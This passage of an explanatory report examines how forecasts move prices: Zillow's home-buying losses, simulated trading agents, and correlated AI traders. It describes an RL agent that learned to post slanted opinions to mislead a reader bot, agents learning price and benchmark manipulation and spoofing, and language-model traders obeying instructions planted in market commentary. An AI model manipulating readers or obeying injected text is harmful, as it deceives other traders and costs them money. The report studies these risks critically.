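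That experiment suggests that a forecast may have more influence on people who see it before they have studied the question, although the anchors it used did not come from AI. This might help explain why sellers respond to the Zestimate more than buyers do. A seller can see it before choosing a list price, whereas a buyer has also seen the list price and usually the home. But the measurements for sellers and buyers are too different to show whether this explanation is right.

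AI agents may also read forecasts, and language models can show anchoring too. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) tests for this by replacing a low number in a question with a high one and measuring how the probabilities of different answers change. Such results depend heavily on the details of the test, so one test of one model is a poor guide to how trading agents will respond to a published forecast. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) tried 2,430 combinations of model, question, instructions and other choices to show how researchers can reach different conclusions about whether language models anchor.

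### From houses to AI forecasts

The advice could change the pathologists' answers but not the number of tumor cells. Experiments like this measure only the first part of a forecast's influence, how far it moves people's beliefs. The second part is how far the outcome moves when beliefs do. If a forecast moves readers' beliefs halfway toward it, and the outcome moves by 0.2 for each unit of change in those beliefs, the influence is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The Zestimate studies measure both parts together, so they are more informative about *a*, but only for houses.

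An automated estimate would probably influence the price of a large company's shares less than the price of a house. The shares have thousands of traders, many with their own valuations, and some can profit by betting against a forecast they consider wrong. A house has one owner, who may sell only a few times in a lifetime and can choose the list price after looking at one website. An obscure event contract with few traders may be more like a house. Yu's finding suggests that a forecast would matter most where people have little else to help them agree on a price.

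AI forecasts may also gain influence because they are accurate. As they improve, a sensible reader should follow them more closely. Training people to resist anchoring would not change this, and might make their decisions worse if it led them to ignore good forecasts.

At an influence of 0.15, a forecaster with a small position would have little reason to exaggerate. In the earlier calculation with one share and λ = 1, it would exaggerate by about 10 cents, compared with $45 at an influence of 0.9. But with 1,000 shares and the same penalty, it would exaggerate by about $104.

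## What happened when Zillow bought homes at its own published estimates?

From 2018 to 2021, Zillow bought and sold houses through a business called Zillow Offers, while also publishing estimates of what houses were worth. For nearly eight months in 2021, it offered some owners the exact price shown on its website. Zillow Offers lost hundreds of millions of dollars. Buying at these prices could have let Zillow's estimates influence sale prices and, through them, its later estimates, but there is little evidence that this caused the loss.

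### From free estimates to cash offers

Zillow Offers bought homes for cash, made light repairs and tried to resell them within a few months. The industry calls this "iBuying", short for instant buying. Homeowners pay a fee to avoid showings and a long wait for a buyer.

Gudigantala and Mehrotra (2024), in *When Strength Turns Into Weakness*, describe a cautious start in Phoenix in April 2018. An algorithm estimated what each home was worth, Zillow's pricing experts adjusted the figure, and renovation teams subtracted the cost of repairs. Rich Barton, a co-founder who became chief executive in February 2019, then set a goal of $20 billion in annual revenue within three to five years. That would have required about 15,000 purchases a quarter. Zillow's actual numbers were much lower:

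| Period | Homes bought | Homes sold |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 686 | 177 |
| 2019 | 6,512 | 4,313 |
| 2020 | 4,162 | 5,337 |
| April to June 2021 | 3,805 | 2,086 |
| July to September 2021 | 9,680 | 3,032 |

On February 25, 2021, Zillow began using the Zestimate as its initial cash offer for eligible homes in more than 20 cities (*Zillow Starts Making Cash Offers For the Zestimate*, Zillow, 2021). Zillow said this showed its confidence in the estimate, and cited a median error of 1.9% for homes on the market. The invitation to "sell to Zillow for your Zestimate" appeared on more than 500,000 properties, according to *Zillow's Price Estimates Are Now Cash Offers in Homebuying Push* (Claims Journal, 2021). The offer did not bind Zillow to pay that amount. Before paying, it sent an inspector to check its information about the home, and it deducted taxes and fees.

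Zillow's purchases more than doubled in the second quarter of 2021 and again in the third. On October 18, it stopped making new purchases for the rest of the year, citing a backlog of renovations. On November 2, it announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce.

Zillow took a $304 million write-down in its third-quarter results because it had bought homes for more than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow, 2021). That is about $31,000 for each home it bought in the quarter. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had not yet bought. Kahn (2021) reported in *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* that it had already contracted to buy about 8,200 homes.

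Barton explained that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". GeekWire reported that he also told shareholders the business could make steady profits only at a very large scale, which would tie up too much capital.

### Could the estimate have fed on itself?

A feedback loop could exist only if the estimate affected what owners expected, what Zillow offered and the sale price in public records, and if those records affected later estimates.

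Sellers raise their asking prices when the Zestimate rises, which is good evidence that estimates affect owners' expectations. A cash offer might strengthen this effect, because an owner who can sell to Zillow for $400,000 has little reason to accept $380,000 from anyone else. The estimate then becomes something like a minimum price. But nobody appears to have measured whether owners relied on the Zestimate more once Zillow was willing to pay it.

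Zillow's announcement shows that the estimate determined some initial offers, but not how many homes Zillow eventually bought at that price. Zillow often seems to have paid more.

Zillow's purchase prices entered public records. Lambert (2022), in *Zillow's $6 billion home flipping business was a disaster*, used such records and real estate databases to trace a house near Cincinnati. The owners asked $338,500 in mid-2021, but Zillow paid $350,000. It relisted the house at $366,000 and accepted $329,000 three months later.

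The effect of these records on later estimates is the least certain part of the loop. Because the Zestimate draws on public records, Zillow's purchases could have raised the estimates of similar homes. But Zillow could have excluded those purchases, and it did not say in its announcement whether it did. Zillow's asking price when it relisted a home could also have affected the estimate.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect might have been. Suppose the homes in a neighborhood are worth $400,000 each, and the estimate is the average of recent sale prices. Zillow buys a share s of the homes at 7% above the estimate, the largest markup that investors alleged in a lawsuit. The influence of the estimate on all other sales is 0.15, as Malik and Manzoor found. The next estimate is then

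(1 − s) × [400,000 + 0.15 × (estimate − 400,000)] + s × 1.07 × estimate

Repeating this until the estimate stops changing gives:

| Zillow's share of sales | Final estimate | Price Zillow pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $400,300 | $428,400 |
| 6% | $402,100 | $430,300 |
| 25% | $411,300 | $440,100 |
| 50% | $435,900 | $466,400 |

At a share of 6%, Zillow overpays by about $30,300. The loop accounts for only $2,100 of this, and the markup accounts for the rest. Without the markup, the estimate would return to $400,000, and Zillow's purchases would only make existing errors last longer.

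Americans bought about 6 million homes in 2021, so Zillow's 9,680 purchases were less than 1% of the sales in a typical quarter. Its share was higher in some neighborhoods, since it operated in only some cities and aimed for homes priced between $200,000 and $400,000. The feedback loop could have mattered in a neighborhood where Zillow bought one in four homes. Lambert concluded that Zillow probably helped bid up prices but was unlikely to have moved the national market alone.

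Resales would normally correct the error, because each one records a price that an ordinary buyer was willing to pay. The Cincinnati house would have raised nearby estimates when Zillow bought it and lowered them when Zillow sold it. But in the third quarter, Zillow bought more than three homes for each one it sold, so the corrections would have lagged behind the purchases.

The resale prices are also evidence against a very strong loop. If the influence had been close to 1, buyers would have paid whatever price the estimate suggested, and Zillow could have resold its homes without a loss. But KeyBanc, an investment bank, found that 66% of 650 homes in Zillow's inventory were listed for less than Zillow had paid, according to GeekWire. A weaker loop could still have raised the purchase prices somewhat.

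### Forecasting in a changing market

When Zillow bought a home, it had to predict what the home would sell for three to six months later. Gudigantala and Mehrotra point out that the accuracy Zillow reported for the Zestimate did not measure this. Zillow compared each sale price with the estimate on the date of sale, which tested only how well the Zestimate estimated current values.

The 1.9% error in the announcement was also misleading because it applied to homes already on the market, while Zillow says most of the homes it bought were not yet listed. For homes off the market, Gudigantala and Mehrotra give a median error of 7.49%, or about $30,000 on a $400,000 home. An error that size is harmless on a free website, but it is larger than the profit a company can expect from buying and reselling a home.

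Growth in home sales also slowed while Zillow was buying fastest. Kahn reports that the number of sales of American homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000 was 48% higher in May 2021 than a year earlier, but that growth had fallen to about 3% by early November. Kahn also describes a Bank of America study of more than 300 homes that Zillow had bought and put up for sale. Zillow first listed these homes at an average of 5% more than it paid, then made repeated cuts that averaged about 6% of the original asking price.

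This supports Barton's explanation, but other companies were forecasting prices in the same market. Opendoor, Offerpad and Redfin did not announce a pause, and Gudigantala and Mehrotra found that none of Zillow's competitors had losses as severe. Forecasting was probably a large part of the problem, but it doesn't explain why Zillow did so much worse.

### Sellers who knew more than the buyer

A homeowner knows about problems an algorithm may miss, such as noisy neighbors or a damp basement. Owners whose homes are worth less than the estimate have the most reason to accept an offer based on it. This adverse selection leaves the buyer with too many of those homes, even if its estimates are right on average.

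If Zillow offers $400,000 for a home and charges a 5% fee, the owner gets $380,000. An owner who could sell for $420,000 elsewhere will probably refuse, while one who could get only $370,000 will accept. Zillow's profit has to come from owners who would take somewhat less than the market price to sell quickly.

In *Why is Intermediating Houses So Difficult?*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2022) found that iBuyers earned a spread of about 5% and chose markets where homes sold easily and automated estimates were accurate. A simple model based on each home's features explained the iBuyers' prices well, so their offers probably missed whatever such a model leaves out. The researchers also modeled the market to see how much inaccuracy the business could tolerate. One of them wrote in an article for Columbia Business School that an error just above 5% of a home's value can attract enough problem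 homes to make iBuyers' market share collapse.

Their data covered 2013 to 2018, according to Stanford's business school, so they do not measure what happened to Zillow in 2021. Zillow's inspections should also have caught some of the hidden defects, and adverse selection affected the company from the beginning, so it cannot explain the sudden loss unless something made it worse. A lower fee may have done so. Gudigantala and Mehrotra say Zillow cut its fee to 1% in 2021, when Opendoor charged 5%. At 1%, the owner in the example would receive $396,000, and many more owners of overvalued homes would gain by selling to Zillow.

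### Bids above the model

Zillow deliberately raised its bids in 2021 to buy more homes, according to several accounts. Employees called the effort "Project Ketchup" because its purpose was to catch up with Opendoor. Investors who later sued Zillow alleged that managers added up to 7% to the algorithm's price through adjustments called overlays, according to *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington. Zillow had publicly credited the rise in purchases to better pricing models and strong demand.

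Zillow disputes the investors' account. Its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, described the overlays as manual adjustments to make the algorithm more accurate. The Court declined, and three weeks later Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*. The settlement needs a judge's approval. The case never went to trial, so no jury has decided which account is right.

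Other evidence supports the claim that Zillow put growth first. Its chief financial officer told analysts, "We made a decision that we needed to increase our acquisition pace", according to The Real Deal's *Hubris vs machines vs humans* (2021). Inman's *Zillow raced to catch up with Opendoor in a secret initiative* (2021), citing Business Insider, reports that an anonymous employee in southern California recalled Zillow buying 74% of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, when executives wanted 50% to 60%. Barton gave a conversion rate of 10% for serious sellers, so the employee's figure may be a local or short-lived peak.

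Zillow may have had a sensible reason for the overlays at first. The investors' lawyers at Hagens Berman acknowledge in their *Brief in Opposition* (2026) that Zillow's algorithmic offers had been losing to competitors' offers. If the model's estimates were too low while prices were rising fast, a markup could have corrected them, but the same markup would have become an overpayment once growth slowed. The forecasting problem and the higher bids may therefore have combined to cause much of the loss.

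A 7% markup on a $400,000 home is $28,000, close to the $31,000 write-down per purchase. But 7% was the alleged maximum, and the typical markup may have been much smaller. The higher bids are still the best explanation for why Zillow lost so much more than its competitors, which apparently did not choose to raise theirs.

### The shortage of contractors

Zillow's renovation backlog delayed its home sales as the market slowed. Its home-buying division had third-quarter revenue of $1.2 billion, below the $1.45 billion Zillow had forecast. Zillow blamed the shortfall mainly on limited capacity to renovate and resell homes. According to an employee cited by Inman, holding a home cost $225 a day in capital, taxes, insurance and other fees. At that rate, a three-month delay would cost about $20,000 per home.

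Contractors were scarce nationwide, but Zillow seems to have made its own shortage worse. Inman describes contractors who postponed or refused Zillow's projects because its competitors paid more for the same work. Zillow had less money for repairs because it was paying more for the homes.

The renovation backlog explains the slow sales better than it explains the write-down, which Zillow attributed to the prices it had paid. Faster renovations could have let Zillow sell some homes before the market slowed, but they could not have made the homes worth what Zillow paid for them.

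### Publishing a price and paying it

The case is good evidence that an estimate can be useful to readers and still be a poor basis for trading. Readers can ignore an estimate that looks wrong. But when a company offers to buy homes at its own estimates, owners can accept offers that are too high and refuse those that are too low, so Zillow's losses on overvalued homes are not offset by equal gains on undervalued ones.

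Zillow also had conflicting reasons to distort its estimates. Low estimates would have helped it buy homes cheaply, and high ones would have helped it resell them. In September 2021, it forecast that American home prices would rise another 11.7% over the next 12 months (Lambert, 2021, *Zillow changes its 2022 real estate outlook*). It ended that month with 9,790 homes in inventory, so it stood to gain if buyers believed the forecast. But there is no evidence that Zillow chose the number for that reason, and it apparently bid above its own estimates, which is the opposite of what a manipulative buyer would do.

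A better test of the feedback loop would compare neighborhoods where Zillow bought many homes with similar ones where it bought few. If estimates of other homes rose more in the first group immediately after Zillow's purchases entered the records, and fell after its resales, the loop probably operated. Researchers would need the estimates that people saw at the time and would have to know whether the algorithm counted Zillow's own purchases. Without that information, they cannot tell from Zillow's losses whether, or how much, the feedback contributed to them.

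## Do trading agents learn to move prices, and do markets correct them?

Trading agents in simulated markets have learned to profit by moving prices, although the evidence is thin and the conditions were favorable. In a simulation, a researcher can measure the effect of a trader's published messages by running the same session with and without them, which nobody could do with Zillow's purchases. In real prediction markets, other traders push a distorted price back, but slowly. In one large experiment on small markets, more than half of the distortion remained after two months.

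### An agent that trades and posts

*Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) describes the experiment closest to a system that both publishes and trades. The agent trades a share and posts opinions about it instead of numerical forecasts, and another trader reads the posts and acts on them.

Byrd built a simulated exchange that replayed the orders traders had sent to Nasdaq for eight companies and one fund on five days. The agent and the reader added their own orders to this stream and could move the simulated price, but their orders did not change the replayed ones.

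About every 30 seconds, the agent looked at recent orders and its own holdings and chose how many shares to buy or sell, with a position limit of 1,000 shares long or short. It also chose the tone of a post, on a numerical scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. A small language model then wrote the post in that tone, in the style of an opinionated stock analyst.

The agent learned through reinforcement learning, trying different actions and coming to favor those that brought a higher reward. Its reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value. Byrd gave it no other goal and did not tell it what either number did.

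The reader checked a sample of posts about once a minute. A second language model labeled each post positive, negative or neutral, and the reader traded in the direction of the prevailing label. Byrd ran each program alone, then both together with the agent's posts switched off, and finally with the posts switched on. These are the average results per session:

| Setting | Agent | Reader |
|---|---|---|
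| Each trades alone | $518 | $11 |
| Both trade, no posts from the agent | $533 | −$17 |
| Both trade, the agent posts | $803 | −$20 |

With posting switched on, the agent's profit rose by 50% on average, with increases for seven of the nine symbols. The reader's losses grew by 14%. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to use its posts to influence the reader's trades to the agent's benefit.

This is plausible, but the reader lost only about $2 more per session while the agent gained $270 more, so the rest of the gain must have come from somewhere else. The reader's orders may have moved the price and let the agent trade with the replayed orders on better terms. Byrd does not report whether the tone of the posts matched the agent's position, or how an agent that chose its tone at random would have done. The agent also had little opportunity to influence the reader. Byrd generated the other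 posts from about 100 real orders a minute, while the agent posted about twice a minute, so its posts probably made up no more than 2% of the feed.

Chance could also explain much of the gain. Results varied so widely between trials that $270 is only about 1.4 standard errors from zero, even if the trials are treated as independent. Both versions traded on the same days, so a day-by-day comparison might give a clearer answer, but Byrd does not report one. The two declines, for Google and Palantir, seem to come from a few very bad trials. Google's median result hardly changed, but the loss in its worst trial grew from about $1,600 to about $7,400.

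Byrd also trained and tested the agent on the same hour of trading. When Byrd tested the agent without posts on a later half hour, its average profit fell from $518 to $20. There is no such test for the agent with posts, so nobody knows whether it learned a way of influencing readers that would work on another day.

The reader was easy to exploit because it followed a fixed rule and never learned from its losses. Byrd suggests replacing it with a program that learns when to ignore the feed. Alzahrani's model is a reason to expect this to help, since readers in the model can protect themselves by comparing an institution's statements with its trades.

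The language models were small, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and their posts were clumsy. In one post, a model accused other traders of a pump-and-dump scheme (talking up a share in order to sell it) and mentioned a sale of 10,000 shares that had not happened. In another, a model said it was betting on a fall while waiting for the price to rise. A newer model would write more convincing posts. That would matter with human readers, but the reader in this experiment responded only to tone.

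### Profits from price impact alone

A trader who buys shares and later sells them all usually loses money to price impact, because buying raises the price and selling lowers it. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, studied a simulated market where this is not always true. Large orders there move the price less per share than small ones. An order ten times as large has only 1.26 times the lasting effect on the price. A trader can therefore end with no shares and still profit, on average, entirely from having moved the price. Given the simulation's trading costs, this would not be possible if impact grew in proportion to order size.

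Tsaknaki and colleagues compared two ways of finding this profit. A reinforcement learning agent practiced in 500 simulated sessions without knowing how its orders affected the price. The alternative was a program that knew the correct formula but had to estimate its three constants from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders. The researchers also gave an optimizer the true constants as a benchmark. They tested every method in 1,000 new sessions at three levels of volatility, meaning how much the price moves by chance. The average profits, in ten-thousandths of the simulated currency, were:

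| Method | High volatility | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| Formula estimated from 500 orders | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |
| Formula estimated from 5,000 orders | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |
| Optimizer with the true constants | 48 | 25 | 23 |

The learning agent's profit was statistically distinguishable from zero at medium and low volatility. At high volatility, which the researchers based on Microsoft's share price in April 2018, no method made a detectable profit, even when given the true constants.

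The optimizer's expected profit is the same at every level of volatility, since chance movements average out, but high volatility makes the profit harder to detect. With an average profit of 23 and the noise in the high-volatility tests, a trader would need about 60,000 sessions to tell the strategy from luck. That would make the strategy very hard to learn in a real market, where price impact could change long before then.

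The comparison with the estimated formula is more worrying. With only 500 orders, the program's estimates of the constants were often far off, and its strategies lost heavily on average. The learning agent skipped the estimation and made a small profit after the same number of practice runs. A developer could therefore end up with an agent that exploits price impact without intending to or having a good theory of it.

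But the agent's reward could account for much of its pattern of trades. According to the published formula, the reward at each step increased with the amount the agent bought, minus a penalty for large orders, rather than with its trading profit. The agent also had to sell everything at the last step. Tsaknaki and colleagues acknowledge that reversing a sign in the reward makes the agent sell first instead. The test sessions, however, did measure actual profit.

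An agent can also gain from moving a price in one market if the move earns it money elsewhere. Many contracts pay according to a benchmark, a published figure calculated from a separate set of trades. Zhang (2019) points out that the volume of these contracts is often much larger than the volume of the trades that set the benchmark. Suppose a trader raises the benchmark by 10 cents by overpaying $500 in those trades. If the trader's contracts cover 100,000 units and gain $1 per unit for each $1 rise in the benchmark, they are now worth $10,000 more.

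*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) simulates one trader with a stake in a financial benchmark among many simple traders with none. Some versions of this trader followed fixed rules, and others used reinforcement learning. The manipulator did worse in the market, but its gain from the benchmark more than made up for this. The traders as a group gained less from trading with each other, and anyone holding the opposite side of the benchmark contracts lost. An overseer who checked only the manipulator's trading account would see poor trades and might not suspect manipulation.

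Some algorithms could learn to spoof, which means placing orders they intend to cancel in order to mislead other traders about supply or demand. Spoofing is illegal in the United States. In *Can Algorithms Learn to Manipulate the Order Book in Electronic Markets?*, Cartea (2023) described conditions under which a learning algorithm will begin to spoof, and found that Nasdaq market data met them. The incentive to spoof can therefore exist in a real market, but this finding doesn't show that any algorithm trading there has learned to do it.

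### How long a distorted price lasts

None of these simulations includes skilled rivals who notice a wrong price and trade against it. Many economists have expected such rivals to undo manipulation almost at once. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) tested this on Manifold, a prediction market website where users at the time traded with a currency they could convert only into charitable donations.

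The experiment covered 817 yes-or-no markets on subjects such as elections, wars and AI. Between December 2023 and April 2024, the researchers randomly assigned each market to one of three groups. In the first group, they bought enough YES shares to raise the price by 5 percentage points. In the second, they bought enough NO shares to lower it by 5 points, and in the third they did nothing. Because the trades were unrelated to any news, a lasting difference between the groups had to come from the trades.

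The first two groups started 10 points apart. The gap shrank to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Other traders had corrected a quarter of the distortion within a week and 44% within 60 days.

The speed of correction in the first week depended on the market:

| Feature of the market | Corrected with the feature | Corrected without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
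| Same question on Metaculus, another forecasting site | 47% | 23% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| At least the median number of comments | 31% | 16% |

Only the difference for recent trading is significant at the 5% level, and the researchers did not assign these features at random. But the pattern fits their model. A trader who sees a price of 55% cannot tell whether someone bought on good information or for no reason. If traders partly adopt the market's estimate as their own, they have less reason to push the price back. A second forecast on Metaculus gives them something to compare the price with.

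In the model, a distortion can also last even if traders ignore the price when forming their beliefs. In a simulation with 11 traders who disagreed about the event, only about 40% of a 5-point shift disappeared. The traders had limited money and disliked risk, so none of them would bet enough to restore the old price.

These markets were tiny, with an average of 27 traders, and the researchers excluded any market where the trade would have cost more than about $2. They repeated the experiment in 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars, shifting prices by 4 points at an average cost of $15.72. Prices again moved partly back, perhaps somewhat faster. Manifold closed those markets in February 2025, so the researchers have complete data for only six days.

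Rasooly and Rozzi expect the same shift to last longer in a market worth millions, because undoing it would take more money and an expensive trade would look better informed. Their own data suggest the opposite, since busier markets corrected faster, but none was anywhere near that size. They also describe an earlier racetrack experiment in which the effect of random bets vanished within about 20 minutes. However, the experimenter had canceled the bets after about 12 minutes, and the result of the race was known soon afterward.

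A lasting price distortion doesn't necessarily make the manipulator money. On Manifold, a formula sets the price, so a manipulator who buys and immediately sells only breaks even. If other traders push the price partly back before the sale, the manipulator loses money. The manipulator profits only if other people follow the trade and push the price further, or if there is a gain from elsewhere, such as a contract on another exchange or a change in the event itself. The experiment used only trades. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest studying whether comments can also move prices, which would test the publication channel.

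### When a market price affects the event

Nechepurenko's account of prediction markets addresses the next step, from the price to the event. Its main claim is that a price affects behavior only if people treat it as a credible sign of what others believe. Nechepurenko proposes an index of credibility for a price move:

persistence × one-sidedness × breadth

Persistence compares price changes over 30 minutes with changes over five minutes, and is above 1 if moves tend to continue. One-sidedness is the difference between the amounts bought and sold, divided by their total. Breadth is 1 minus a measure of how concentrated trading is among a few people. With persistence of 1.2, one-sidedness of 0.7 and breadth of 0.8, the index is 0.67.

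Nechepurenko estimates that the index was about 0.68 after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, 0.22 after Joe Biden withdrew from the race and 0.15 after the Trump-Biden debate. On this account, only the move after the assassination attempt was credible enough to change much behavior. But the data did not show how concentrated trading was, so Nechepurenko assumed a moderate value for all three events. Nechepurenko also claims that behavior changes only when the index passes some threshold, but does not estimate it.

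The index could give a high score to a manipulated price. Nechepurenko notes that one-sided trading in a thin market can mean either agreement or manipulation. Persistence is also weak evidence of information, because the random trades on Manifold still affected prices weeks later. Measuring breadth should reveal a single large trader, but only if the exchange can tell when several accounts belong to the same person.

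Timing may make the problem worse. Nechepurenko argues that the Polymarket contract on the 2024 election had the most influence on public discussion from June to August, when trades still had a large effect on its price. A trader who wanted to influence the campaign through the price could have moved it for less money then than later, and more people would have noticed the change.

Nechepurenko also expects feedback to be weaker when a poll or a rival market contradicts the price. Rival prices are common, and even the odds on a single exchange could be inconsistent. On 62 of the last 65 days before the election, the prices of the Harris and Trump contracts on at least one major exchange did not add up to $1.

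The direction of the effect is also uncertain. On the day of the Brexit referendum, betting markets gave Remain about a 75% chance, and Leave won. The odds may have been wrong, or they may have made Remain supporters complacent, and we can't tell which from one result.

Nechepurenko states that the size of the effect "remains an open empirical question." Donors and journalists respond to market odds, polls, debates and private conversations all at the same time. To isolate the effect of the odds, a researcher would need them to change for a reason unrelated to the campaign, as Zillow's estimates did when the company updated its algorithm. Researchers could produce such a change by trading at random. But hardly anyone acts on the price in a market small enough for researchers to move cheaply, and an experiment in a presidential market might affect the election.

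### Traders who changed the outcome itself

Bank traders have influenced a published figure that their own contracts depended on. The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was an average of the interest rates at which large banks said they could borrow, and it determined payments on contracts around the world. In 2012, Barclays, whose estimates were used to calculate LIBOR, admitted that its staff had submitted false ones to benefit the bank's traders. Shearer and Rauterberg trace the later scrutiny of financial benchmarks to this scandal.

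Similar suspicions now surround event contracts. In April 2026, Polymarket users twice won bets on unexpected jumps in the Paris temperature, according to *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim. The readings came from a sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport. The market had given one of the temperatures less than a 1% chance, and an unknown user won about $34,000, according to Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets*.

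Météo-France, the French weather service, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police, citing physical findings on one of its instruments. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that betting on each of the two days was more than double the usual amount for Paris that month. These reports describe suspected tampering, but none identifies a culprit or proves that a bettor was responsible.

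In June 2026, a song by Malcolm Todd briefly reached first place on Spotify's daily US chart, according to Castle, a company that sells tools for detecting fake accounts. Kalshi was offering a contract on whether he would have a number-one song that month, and traders had earlier put the chance at about 2.5%. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song to fourth. There is no public proof that a bettor paid for the streams, and no evidence that the singer or his team was involved.

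If bettors were behind these events, they changed a measurement without making Paris warmer or getting more people to listen to the song. This is often cheaper than changing the event itself. The incentive depends on how much the interference raises the chance of winning and how many contracts the trader holds. In Castle's example, raising the chance from 20% to 70% adds 50 cents to the expected value of each $1 contract. With 10,000 contracts, interference that costs less than $5,000 would be worthwhile, ignoring the risk of getting caught.

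Some exchanges settle disputed results by a vote among holders of a digital token. Nechepurenko points out that someone with enough tokens could influence the official result without changing the event or its measurement, and that the market price would partly reflect how traders expected the vote to go.

Other traders can correct a false price only while the contract is open, and a false measurement has to last only until the exchange uses it to settle the contract. Spotify corrected its chart after Kalshi had settled the contract on the original ranking.

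## What happens when many agents rely on the same forecasts?

A forecast can have a large influence on a price even if each trader who acts on it has little effect. Suppose a trader buys enough shares to raise the price by a tenth of a cent for each dollar that a forecast rises. The forecast's influence through that trader is 0.001, which is too small to notice. If 500 traders respond in the same way, the influence is 0.5, so exaggerating the forecast by a dollar raises the price by 50 cents.

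The traders could act on similar forecasts without reading a published number if they asked the same AI model, as Robinhood's customers can. Different models can also give similar forecasts if their developers trained them on much the same text.

### The losses of August 2007

Traders who never communicate can still hurt each other by using similar methods. In the second week of August 2007, many hedge funds that chose shares by computer lost large amounts within three days. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo did not have the funds' trading records, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* they simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind. It bought shares that had just done badly and bet against shares that had just done well. The strategy lost nearly 7% from August 7 to 9, then regained almost 6% on August 10. Real funds traded with borrowed money, which multiplied their losses.

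Khandani and Lo proposed that at least one large fund had closed its positions in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash. This lowered the prices of shares it owned and raised the prices of shares it had bet against. Other funds held similar positions because they used similar data and methods, so they lost money too. Some then reduced their positions, which moved prices further. The quick rebound suggests that the companies were worth about as much as before.

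Khandani and Lo inferred this from prices and could not confirm who had sold. But their explanation shows why a fund that owns shares in several hundred companies can be riskier than its diversification suggests. The fund's competitors may own the same shares and all want to sell them at once.

### Why more agents don't average out their mistakes

Lo and several colleagues have since studied a similar problem in AI traders. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, divide each agent's order into two parts. One part pushes the price toward the asset's true value. The rest includes everything else, such as reactions to a recent trend or an analyst's opinion. If this second part has variance σ² for each agent, and the average correlation between two agents is ρ, the average over N agents has variance

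(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more agents join the market, but the second stays the same however many there are.

To estimate the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. They varied the gap between price and true value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. For each model, they removed the part of its orders that the price gap explained and compared what was left. The variance was 0.021 for a single model and could not fall below 0.010 for any number of models, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. The formula then gives:

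| Number of agents | Variance if agents are unrelated | Variance at the measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0021 | 0.0111 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
| 1,000 | 0.00002 | 0.0100 |

A thousand of these agents therefore cancel out each other's quirks only about as well as two unrelated ones would. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites an even stronger result from a prediction market, where ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

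More capable models also acted more alike. Across the 21 pairs, a pair's average score on a general knowledge and reasoning test explained 58% of the variation in correlation, and its average user rating on a chatbot comparison site explained 47%. Whether the same company made both models had no clear effect. A firm that buys models from several suppliers may therefore get less variety than it expects.

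This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only seven models. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the statistical tests probably overstate certainty. The models ranged from a small Llama model to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a weak model that answers erratically will correlate poorly with all the others. Some of the shared behavior may also be sensible, since the analysts' views in a scenario could contain useful information.

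### A good signal and a misleading one

Agents that behave similarly help a market if they are right. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value began at 100, jumped to 120 in round 33 and fell to 90 in round 66. Language models traded alongside "noise traders", which bought and sold at random. Each model saw the recent prices, its own holdings and a slightly inaccurate signal of the true value.

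As language models replaced the noise traders, the price followed the true value more and more closely. This happened with each of the three models tested, although each market contained only one of them at a time. With no noise traders left, the average distance between price and value was:

| Model | Order size per unit of mispricing | Average distance from true value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 |
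| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst because it traded most cautiously when the price was wrong.

The researchers then added eight pieces of market commentary to what every agent read in every round. All eight claimed that the value signal was 25–30% too high. When the true value jumped from 100 to 120, an agent that believed the commentary would estimate it at only 92 to 96, so it would sell at a price near 100 when it should have bought.

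Mispricing in this experiment grew as the language models' share of traders rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. When all the traders were language models, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as in a market of only noise traders. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders pushed the price in the right direction, compared with 54% for Haiku and 68% for Gemini. When the commentary was vague and mixed, all three models traded in the right direction every time.

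The commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly tests whether models follow instructions in the text they read. That alone might make a model that follows instructions well do worse here. The market had no informed traders who ignored the commentary and could profit from buying the underpriced asset. The result is a reasonable warning about relying on a shared source that nobody checks, but the effect would probably be smaller in a market with such traders.

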